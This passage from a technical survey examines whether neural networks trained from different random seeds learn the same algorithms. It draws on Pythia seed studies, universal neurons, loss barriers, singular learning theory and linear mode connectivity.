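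Divergence can therefore come from models learning the same things in a different order. The reconvergence of larger models fits this explanation. The smallest models barely reconverge, and finish with about the same level of agreement as at the start, when they agreed only because none had learned anything.

Reconvergence begins at about the time induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict the next token. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincide. The learning rate also stops rising at about step 2,000, and this change could equally affect how fast the models change.

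Agreement between models trained from different seeds depends heavily on the kind of word. The models converge on frequent words and on function words, such as "the", "she" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they end training further apart on rare tokens than they began. Function words are mostly frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and word class supported the same pattern.

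The results for the 410-million-parameter models may understate how well normal runs agree. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of the ten possible pairs include seed 3. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers at this size, with sudden jumps in loss and unusually low final accuracy.

### Skills that some seeds never learn

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a skill that one model has and another lacks. One such skill is indirect object identification, which a model shows by ending Sun and Toneva's sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds of every Pythia size on this and several other skills. Whether a model ever learned a skill depended on its seed, and larger models learned them more often.

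Another task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, including the two unstable runs. Models trained from different seeds learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

When a skill did appear, it usually appeared abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They forced 16 attention heads in the earlier checkpoint to attend to the same tokens as in the later one, without changing anything else. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They chose the 16 heads that helped most on the prompt in question, so the effect would probably be somewhat weaker on new prompts.

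In one experiment, small transformers were trained from different seeds on an artificial task whose correct attention pattern was known. The models learned the parts of that pattern in different orders and at different times. Two models can therefore differ at any given step even when they are heading toward the same solution. But real training runs end, and the final model lacks any skill it would have learned later.

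*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that abilities tend to develop after about the same number of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. The study predates the extra Pythia seeds, so it had only one run per size and could not measure how much the timing varies between seeds.

### Neurons and heads that recur

If two models differed only by the symmetries of their architecture, every neuron (a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer) in one would have a counterpart in the other with the same activation on every input. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, so reordering is the only listed symmetry that applies to them, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change their activations.

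Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that behave alike across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and called the neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, exceeded 0.5.

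Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium passed the threshold for a match across seeds, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The best-matching neurons tended to be at similar depths. The threshold is arbitrary, but the shares are so low that these models are clearly not copies of one another with their neurons reordered. They could still follow the same steps at a higher level, with those steps distributed differently across their neurons.

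Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) later found a slightly higher share of universal neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the final share was 11.33%, and with 0.6 it was 2.41%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next.

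Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, a model can lose about 94% of its neurons with little effect, which is surprising enough to need replication. Much of the damage came from universal neurons in the first layer, so the result may reflect the importance of that layer more than that of universal neurons in general.

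Attention heads recur across seeds more clearly than neurons do, at least when the heads do something simple. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the token just before the current one, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads emerged around step 1,000 in every size. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token.

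The heads' location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A head's position within a layer is arbitrary, and alignment can correct for it, but the usual alignment methods match units only within corresponding layers. A difference in layer could therefore leave a barrier between two models even if their heads perform the same function. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so whether they perform the same function is still an open question.

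Researchers rarely check more complicated circuits in a second seed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit from one seed as definitive, and compares heads by their attention scores, which have the same meaning in every seed. An exception is *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which repeated its experiments on small transformers with five sets of starting weights and found that its main results about how induction heads form mostly held across them.

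### Transferring a circuit to another model

If two models use the same circuit, knowing the circuit in one should help find it in the other. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this between models of different sizes. They scored each attention head and feed-forward block in a small model by its importance for a task. They trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for a larger model, so that the larger model's highest-scoring parts would preserve its answers.

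For Llama-3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, they tested the matrix on tasks it had not been trained on. On their measure of how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior, the transferred circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. Transfer worked less well across larger gaps in size, and much less well for Qwen-2.5 models.

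The conversion matrix has about 370,000 trainable parameters, so it might find the important parts of the larger model without help from the smaller one. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the smaller model's scores to test this, the average fell to about 0.30, so most of the improvement over random circuits depends on the smaller model. Indirect object identification is an exception, with 0.31 for the transferred circuit and 0.28 for the scrambled one. The study also doesn't compare seeds, which would test more directly whether separate training runs produce the same circuit.

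### When a comparison is too flexible

The problem of flexible mappings is worse when researchers compare a network with an algorithm. The usual framework is causal abstraction, which tests whether the network's internal states play the same causal role as the algorithm's variables:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the name that appears twice in the sentence.
2. Train a map that locates this variable in the network's activations.
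3. Run the network on one sentence, but replace the variable with its value from another sentence.
4. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Most studies allow only linear maps in step 2. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can recognize the input and look up the value the algorithm would have computed, so researchers would credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

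In experiments on indirect object identification, flexible maps between an algorithm's variables and a model's activations reached 100% accuracy in untrained Pythia models. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Two seeds could therefore pass this test for the same algorithm even if neither uses it.

Restricting the complexity of the maps makes the scores somewhat informative again. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity a map needs depends on what the network has learned. But there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. If no linear map works, the network may use a different algorithm, or it may store the same one in a nonlinear form.

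Similar representations are weak evidence of the same computation. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the Pythia models' internal states. The classifiers worked about equally well for most seeds of the same model size, and the researchers concluded that representations are stable across seeds. But a classifier detects only that information is present, not how the network uses it. For example, two addition networks both represent the numbers they add even if they use different frequencies, or if one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm.

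Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret, can find different features in the same language model when researchers change the autoencoder's seed, as Biderman and colleagues note. If two language models yield different lists of features, the difference may come from the autoencoders.

### Groups that follow different rules

Models can be compared by their behavior on unfamiliar inputs, without choosing a map between them, if the training data fit more than one rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test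 strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

Each combination of settings had 15 models, from five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, they divided as follows:

| Layers | Models | Always followed counting | Followed the first symbol | Followed nesting at least 90% of the time |
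|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The 18 models in the fourth column accepted a test string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule alone on familiar strings, because it would have failed on many of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the finished model suppresses only on familiar inputs. These models may therefore differ from the counting models in one leftover part rather than in their whole algorithm.

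All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count, so a modest change in the training settings removed a split that the seed had produced. In other settings, though, changing only the starting weights or only the data order could change accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, rather than following it to some degree. Their one-layer models support this better than their deeper ones, since 147 of the 180 models with two or three layers fall outside the strict groups in the table. A looser definition counts a model as following one of the two main rules if it settled at no more than 20% or at least 80% nesting, and 53% of all 270 models met it.

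The models' attention also helped to predict their behavior. Some heads responded to the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models with a head that did this on familiar strings, 96% followed the rule on most test strings. But when Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, some of these models followed the rule more often. So the presence of such a head can indicate which group a model belongs to, even though the head works against that group's rule.

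### Clusters and gradual variation

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from enough seeds to see the whole distribution of results. One task was to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim does bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb ("Does the dog that can swim bark?"), while a simpler rule moves the first one ("Can the dog that swim does bark?"). The training examples fitted both rules.

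Of 80 six-layer models trained from different seeds, most followed the correct rule on every test sentence, and some never did. Three-layer models formed a single group that was right about 70% of the time. The larger models formed separate clusters because they could apply either rule consistently, while the smaller ones applied neither reliably.

When models trained from different seeds fall into high-scoring and low-scoring clusters, the split can be an artifact of scoring. Suppose a model must write 40 digits and gets credit only if all are right. If each digit is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the model succeeds on 67% of attempts. At 90% per digit, it succeeds on only 1.5%, so a moderate difference in skill looks like the difference between success and failure. Zhao and colleagues trained models from 200 seeds at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits,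 then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. The clusters remained when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the loss on the worst digit, so scoring alone doesn't explain them.

Their experiment with a larger language model is less informative about algorithms. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the models fell into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the level of guessing. The clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the required format. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format with every seed.

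Biderman and colleagues write that such clusters correspond to different loss basins and internal mechanisms. Their claim combines the clusters found by Zhao and colleagues, the basins found in the BERT networks of Juneja and colleagues, and the mechanisms found in the parentheses models. Nobody has shown all three together in one set of language models.

The Qwen models' training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak, which is compatible with their multiple-choice scores falling into clusters. Suppose a model can learn 100 separate skills, and each seed has an even chance of learning each one. Most seeds will then learn between 40 and 60, so overall skill will vary only gradually across seeds, even though each skill is either present or absent. The gradual changes that Fehlauer and colleagues measured could likewise be the sum of many abrupt ones.

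So far, language models trained from different seeds have fallen into clear clusters mainly where the training data fit more than one rule, or where a model is barely large enough to learn a skill. Otherwise, models of the same size tend to agree on overall accuracy, predictions for common words, and when simple attention heads form. They differ in which neurons perform a given computation, which layer a head occupies, and what they predict for rare words, but nobody has shown that these differences sort the models into a few distinct types.

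## Whether the local shape of a minimum identifies its algorithm

Measuring a barrier requires two networks and a way to align them. It would be simpler if we could identify the algorithm from the shape of the loss surface around a single minimum. The oldest candidate is flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i\partial w_j$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A minimum is flat if they are all small and sharp if at least one is large.

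Rescaling the weights can change these curvatures without changing the function. In the earlier network with one weight in each of two layers, the output is $w_1w_2x$. If the right answer is $x$ and the average of $x^2$ is 1, the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At the weights (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. At (100, 0.01), they are about 20,000 and 0, although the network computes the same function. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used such symmetries in 2017 to show that simple notions of flatness are unreliable.

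Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, removed this ambiguity before measuring flatness. They scaled each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1, adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate, and matched the units of different networks. Flatter minima still did better on test data, and they lay closer together. Flatness therefore carries some information, but the comparison was largely between good networks and poor ones, because the sharp minima came from starting weights designed to make networks overfit. It is harder to distinguish two networks that do equally well by different methods.

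The BERT text classifiers come close to that harder case, since they have similar accuracy on ordinary examples but rely on different shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues measured each network's sharpness by searching for the small weight change that raised its loss the most. Each weight $w$ could move by at most $0.00001\,(|w|+1)$, and the optimizer searched for 8,192 steps. Sharpness predicted accuracy on the lexical overlap examples poorly, and far less well than the network's position relative to the two clusters, computed from the convexity gap. This also counts against the idea that the barriers arose only because networks with the worse shortcut sit in sharper minima.

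Rescaling the weights can change their measure of sharpness. By this measure, the weights (100, 0.01) are about 650 times as sharp as (1, 1). But all the BERT networks started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in scale are probably too small to explain why sharpness predicted so little.

In large language models, flatness also depends heavily on direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports with 99% confidence that noise of a certain size leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions, but a short step in the worst direction destroys every ability tested.

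### Volume instead of curvature

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a minimum by volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ falls, this volume shrinks, and the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it as

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\,\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)} .$$

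This is the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large.

Consider two landscapes with two weights each. In one the loss is $x^2+y^2$, and in the other it is $x^2y^2$. Both have a minimum of zero at the origin. For $x^2+y^2$, the weights within the tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. For $x^2y^2$, they form a cross along the two axes, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the cross has area

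$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\big).$$

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Area for $x^2+y^2$ | Area for $x^2y^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Halving the tolerance halves the disc, so its coefficient is 1. The area of the cross is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ apart from the logarithm, so its coefficient is ½. The logarithm matters in practice, though. When the tolerance falls a hundredfold, $\sqrt\epsilon$ falls tenfold, but the cross shrinks only by factors of 5.9 and 7.1 in the table. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the general law as

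$$V(\epsilon)\approx\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $m$, the multiplicity, is 1 for the disc and 2 for the cross.

The coefficient reflects this structure, but the Hessian does not. Every second derivative of $x^2y^2$ is zero at the origin, which suggests that the weights can change without raising the loss, yet the loss rises when both weights move away from zero.

At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions, the coefficient is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss never changes contributes nothing, and one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼. Multiplying the curvature by a constant doesn't change the coefficient. For $100x^2+y^2$, the disc becomes a narrow ellipse, but halving the tolerance still halves its area. For the same reason, the rescaled weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have a coefficient of ½.

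The coefficient is therefore close to the measure of size needed to test whether training ends in the largest basin. But if a basin consists only of weights related by internal symmetries, the coefficient includes too much, because it counts every change that keeps the loss low, even changes that alter the algorithm.

### Why a smaller coefficient means a simpler solution

A solution with a small coefficient takes fewer bits to specify because many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Bayesian statistics gives this a practical meaning. Suppose one starts with a broad range of plausible weights and updates on $n$ examples. The region around a minimum with loss $L$ then gets a probability roughly proportional to

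$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller coefficient is more probable by a factor of $n$, the number of examples, raised to the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and coefficients of ½ and 1, the odds are about 100 to 1, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor.

With enough data, a lower loss outweighs simplicity. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a coefficient higher by 10 than a simple one. With 10,000 examples, it has an advantage of 10 for fit and a penalty of 92 for complexity on a logarithmic scale, so the simple solution wins. With a million examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is 138, so the complicated one wins.

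Gradient descent doesn't draw weights from this Bayesian distribution, so it could tend toward different solutions. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence as a hypothesis with some support.

The theory suggests an explanation for grokking in modular addition. A network that memorizes has to store each training sum separately, which should constrain more weights than one method that works for all sums. Memorization would then have the higher coefficient, and a network that had already fitted the training data would drift towards the general algorithm because it takes up more volume. A measured drop in the coefficient would support this prediction, but wouldn't show which general algorithm the network had learned.

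### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimate samples weights near the minimum $w^*$ and averages their loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big).$$

The samples come from a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\big),$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strongly it favors low loss and $\gamma$ how strongly it favors weights near the starting point. The procedure is:

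1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, pull the weights slightly back towards the start, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Average the rise above the starting loss and multiply it by $n\beta$.

An example with one weight shows why this works. If the loss is $cw^2$ and there is no pull towards the start, the average loss of the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives ½, whatever the steepness $c$. If the loss is $cw^4$, the result is ¼.

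*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the sampling method is not guaranteed to give unbiased estimates, but on a small ReLU network its estimates agreed with those from a standard sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on linear networks and found that those that adapt the step size to each weight did best. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) used an adaptive sampler on transformers, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

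Estimates for large models face a more serious problem. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard sampling settings moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. The samples no longer made the same predictions as the model, so the estimate wasn't local. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to keep the samples close, the loss had almost no influence on them.

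Ji and colleagues therefore also used the curvatures to count constrained directions, which requires choosing a minimum curvature for a direction to count as constrained. Over one range, lowering this cutoff a hundredfold raised the count about sixteenfold. Pythia-1B's curvatures have no clear gap between large and small values, so there is no natural cutoff.

### What one number can identify

Even an exact coefficient couldn't identify an algorithm. In the model that computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ on data where the two inputs are always equal, the weights (1, 0) use only the first input and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. The loss around both solutions is proportional to $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, so both have a coefficient of ½.

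One algorithm can also have two coefficients. Let a network with two hidden units compute

$$a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1x)+a_2\mathrm{ReLU}(b_2x),$$

and let the right answer be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for positive and negative inputs. Set $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=0$, so that unit 1 does all the work. If $b_2=1$, unit 1 can compensate for whatever unit 2 adds after a small change in the weights. Zero loss then requires only that $a_1b_1+a_2b_2=1$, and the coefficient is ½. If $b_2=-1$, unit 2 responds to negative inputs, where unit 1 is silent and can't compensate. Zero loss now requires both $a_1b_1=1$ and $a_2b_2=0$, and the coefficient is 1. An idle unit has doubled the coefficient without taking any part in the computation.

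The addition networks trained by Sager and colleagues probably show the same effect on a larger scale, since some learning rules spread the same algorithm over about a hundred more units than others. Sager and colleagues didn't measure the coefficient, but the extra units probably change the number of constrained weights.

The coefficient is more useful for finding when a network changes. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to mark stages in the training of small transformers. One of their models, with 3 million weights, two layers and no feed-forward blocks, went through five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of the first stage at step 900, the third at step 9,000, the fourth at step 17,500, and the fifth at about step 50,000, when training ended. The induction circuit formed during the third and fourth stages. But a change in the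 coefficient couldn't show that the new structure was an induction circuit, which researchers knew from studying the attention heads.

### Coefficients for single components

A more detailed measurement varies only one component's weights, such as those of a single attention head, and freezes the rest. One can also compute the loss on a subset of the data, such as code. Repeating this for different components and subsets gives many coefficients per network, which can show where a computation happens.

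Ji and colleagues tested how well such measurements agree with direct experiments. They had Pythia-1B predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. By switching components off and tracing the effects, they found a circuit of 26 components out of 144. They then estimated a coefficient for every component, using samples that stayed where the model's predictions barely changed. The ranking of components by coefficient correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by how much switching them off changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

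They also tracked all the components across 154 checkpoints. A component's total curvature tended to change when its importance did, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the curvature changes correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with the typical change in importance across all components, so most of the agreement reflects a trend in the whole model.

The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but for the 26 circuit components, changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance. Ji and colleagues explain that these components mainly grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. The count does not measure steepness, so it can stay the same even when a component becomes much more important in this way.

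### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component's contribution to the loss responds to a change in the data. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of component $C$ vary, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one particular token in its context. The susceptibility is

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell-L\big),$$

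where the covariance runs over weights sampled near the minimum. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it. One can also read the susceptibility as the rate at which the component's coefficient would change if the token became more common in the data.

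Each token thus gets a list of numbers, one per head. Baker and colleagues computed these lists for the transformer with 3 million weights, which has 16 heads, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The dominant pattern, in which all the heads respond alike, accounts for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It mostly separates the beginnings of words from their ends.

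The next pattern accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it is much more informative about the induction circuit. It gives one sign to every head in that circuit and the opposite sign to all the others. In the data, it separates repeated token pairs from word endings. Earlier researchers had identified those heads as the induction circuit, so here the local geometry recovered a known circuit.

Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with the same architecture and data but different seeds, and the pattern picked out the induction circuit in all four. Two of the models have two induction heads and two heads that attend to the previous token, while the others have one of each. The method identified the same kind of circuit despite this difference, without first aligning the models' weights.

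Wang and colleagues used the susceptibilities to make maps that place tokens close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways. The maps revealed a previously unknown structure, a group of spacing tokens arranged by how many spaces came before them. The maps also developed similarly in all four models. The models' shared training text makes this similarity less surprising, because the maps show how models respond to text. Two models could produce similar maps while processing repeated tokens by different steps.

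The method also works on somewhat larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in the smallest Pythia model. About half of these clusters match features that sparse autoencoders find. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

### Choosing between two algorithms

If susceptibilities reflect how a model works, they should also predict which training data would change it. Wang and Murfet tested this on the small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. These models can fit their training data by either counting the parentheses or checking their nesting. Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training strings would affect the coefficients of three models that mostly checked the nesting and three that mostly counted.

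The strings that should most raise the coefficient of the nesting models were nearly nested. They would have been correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Wang and Murfet made thousands more of these and put them into the training set in place of other incorrect strings. On the new data, the coefficient rose substantially for models that checked the nesting and barely changed for those that counted. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset:

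| Training data | Average accuracy on test strings that require checking the nesting |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are nearly nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with nearly equal counts | 49.7% |

With the nearly nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. The strings with nearly equal counts moved the models towards nesting, as predicted. The predicted reason was that these strings would raise the coefficient for counting, but they lowered the coefficient for every model, and most of all for those that checked the nesting.

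The coefficient may not be necessary to explain these results. Strings that narrowly fail the nesting rule are hard for a network that checks nesting, so adding many of them could push training towards counting, regardless of the volume around each solution. The method did find these strings without anyone specifying what to look for. But Wang and Murfet first had to sort the models by their behavior on the test strings, so they didn't learn from the geometry that there were two algorithms.

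## When in training the basin is settled

Wang and Murfet steered small transformers towards one algorithm by changing their training data. When the data stay the same, the minimum a run reaches depends on the random starting weights and then on the random order of the examples. To find out when this order stops affecting which minimum a run reaches, researchers copy a network partway through training and continue training each copy on a different order of examples.

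### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the standard version of this experiment:

1. Train a network for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training each copy with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two finished networks.

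Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows how early the copies can split and still end up linearly connected. The team measured error, the share of images a network gets wrong, at 30 points along each line and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

When the copies split before any training, they share every starting weight and differ only in the randomness of training. Even so, only a small MNIST network passed the test. For all the others, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Splitting later changed this:

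| Network | Data | Copies end up connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, the ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers, and the Inception-v3 copies were not connected at any of the splitting points tried.

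Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the CIFAR-10 copies a full training run after the split, regardless of when they split. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the result depends on the state of the network at the split rather than the training time left.

They also found that heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they resumed training from a stage at which two copies of the pruned network would end up connected. The condition is on the pruned network, so *Model Merging* (2026) isn't quite right to describe it as a condition on the full one. Copies of the pruned ResNet-50 ended up connected if they split at epoch 5 or later, while copies of the full network had to split at epoch 18 or later.

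### Changing a single weight

In the branching experiment, new randomness enters at every step after the split, so a barrier could come from one early disturbance or from thousands of later ones. Kwok and colleagues isolated a single disturbance. They trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with the same image alterations and fully deterministic arithmetic, and nudged the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. Without the nudge, the copies stayed identical to the end of training.

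The nudge was either an extra training step on a random batch of examples, rescaled to a chosen size, or random noise in all directions. Its size was expressed relative to the network's initial weights.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier between the original and changed networks at the end. The researchers then made changes of this relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight out of about a million was enough. This change is well below the numerical noise of ordinary hardware, so two runs with the same seed could end up with a barrier between them unless the hardware is forced to repeat its calculations exactly.

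The sensitivity fades quickly. After 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps, the same nudges produced much smaller barriers. After half of training, only nudges of about 10% produced any barrier. The basin therefore seems to settle gradually rather than at one moment. Small disturbances stop moving the network to a different basin early in training, but large ones can still do so until much later. The 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20 is roughly the point at which the ordinary randomness of training stops doing so.

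At the start of training, the direction of a perturbation hardly matters, since random noise and an extra training step both cause high loss barriers. Later, random noise causes lower barriers than an extra training step of the same size.

Kwok and colleagues call this the butterfly effect, after the way tiny differences grow in chaotic systems. The comparison is loose, because in a simple model of a chaotic system the gap between the copies would grow exponentially. They tracked the barrier and the distance between the copies throughout training, and neither grew exponentially.

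Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training lowered the barriers, as did using a wider and shallower network. Doing both lowered them further but didn't remove the barriers caused by nudges at the start of training. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but its appendix reports the opposite for both.

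More randomness doesn't always make networks harder to combine, though. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, summarize the noise in training as

$$\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $\mu$ the momentum, which sets how much each step continues in the direction of earlier ones. Doubling the learning rate thus counts the same as halving the batch. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging two networks raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 percentage points when the learning rate was 0.2, but by only 0.2 points when it was 0.01, even though the individual networks were about equally accurate. With too much noise, the benefit disappeared again. They found a similar benefit from larger learning rates in a small language model that they split in two for the last 20,000 steps of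 training.

These results are consistent with those of Kwok and colleagues if noise has different effects at different times. Large early steps could send copies into different basins, while continued noise could move copies that already share a basin to places where averaging them helps more. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Whether the copies differ only in the order of their units

A nudge might change only which unit performs which function, in which case the barrier would separate two reordered versions of the same solution. To check this, Kwok and colleagues aligned the trained copies with Git Re-Basin's weight matching, but it did not reduce the barriers.

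They infer that the copies compute different functions. They can't rule out that a better, more compute-intensive alignment method would lower the barriers, but they consider it unlikely because weight matching didn't help at all here. Between networks with different starting weights, it usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat, even when other methods do better.

The copies' internal features support the inference, since pairs with higher barriers also had less similar features in the network's last block. For the ResNets, averaging the predictions of two copies helped more when their features were less similar, so at least some of these copies computed different functions.

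The failure of weight matching is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the network is fairly narrow. Frankle and colleagues list the standard ResNet-20 at 274,000 weights, and since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, a version with a million weights is only about twice as wide. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between ResNet-20s only at much greater widths, so a barrier would probably remain here even if the copies had learned the same thing.

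The second reason is that weight matching begins with the units in their original order, and copies that started from the same weights may retain traces of those weights. These traces would make the original order look like a good match even if some units had exchanged roles. But the search does sometimes reorder units. In the ResNets, it moved more units when the barrier was higher, though the relationship was weak.

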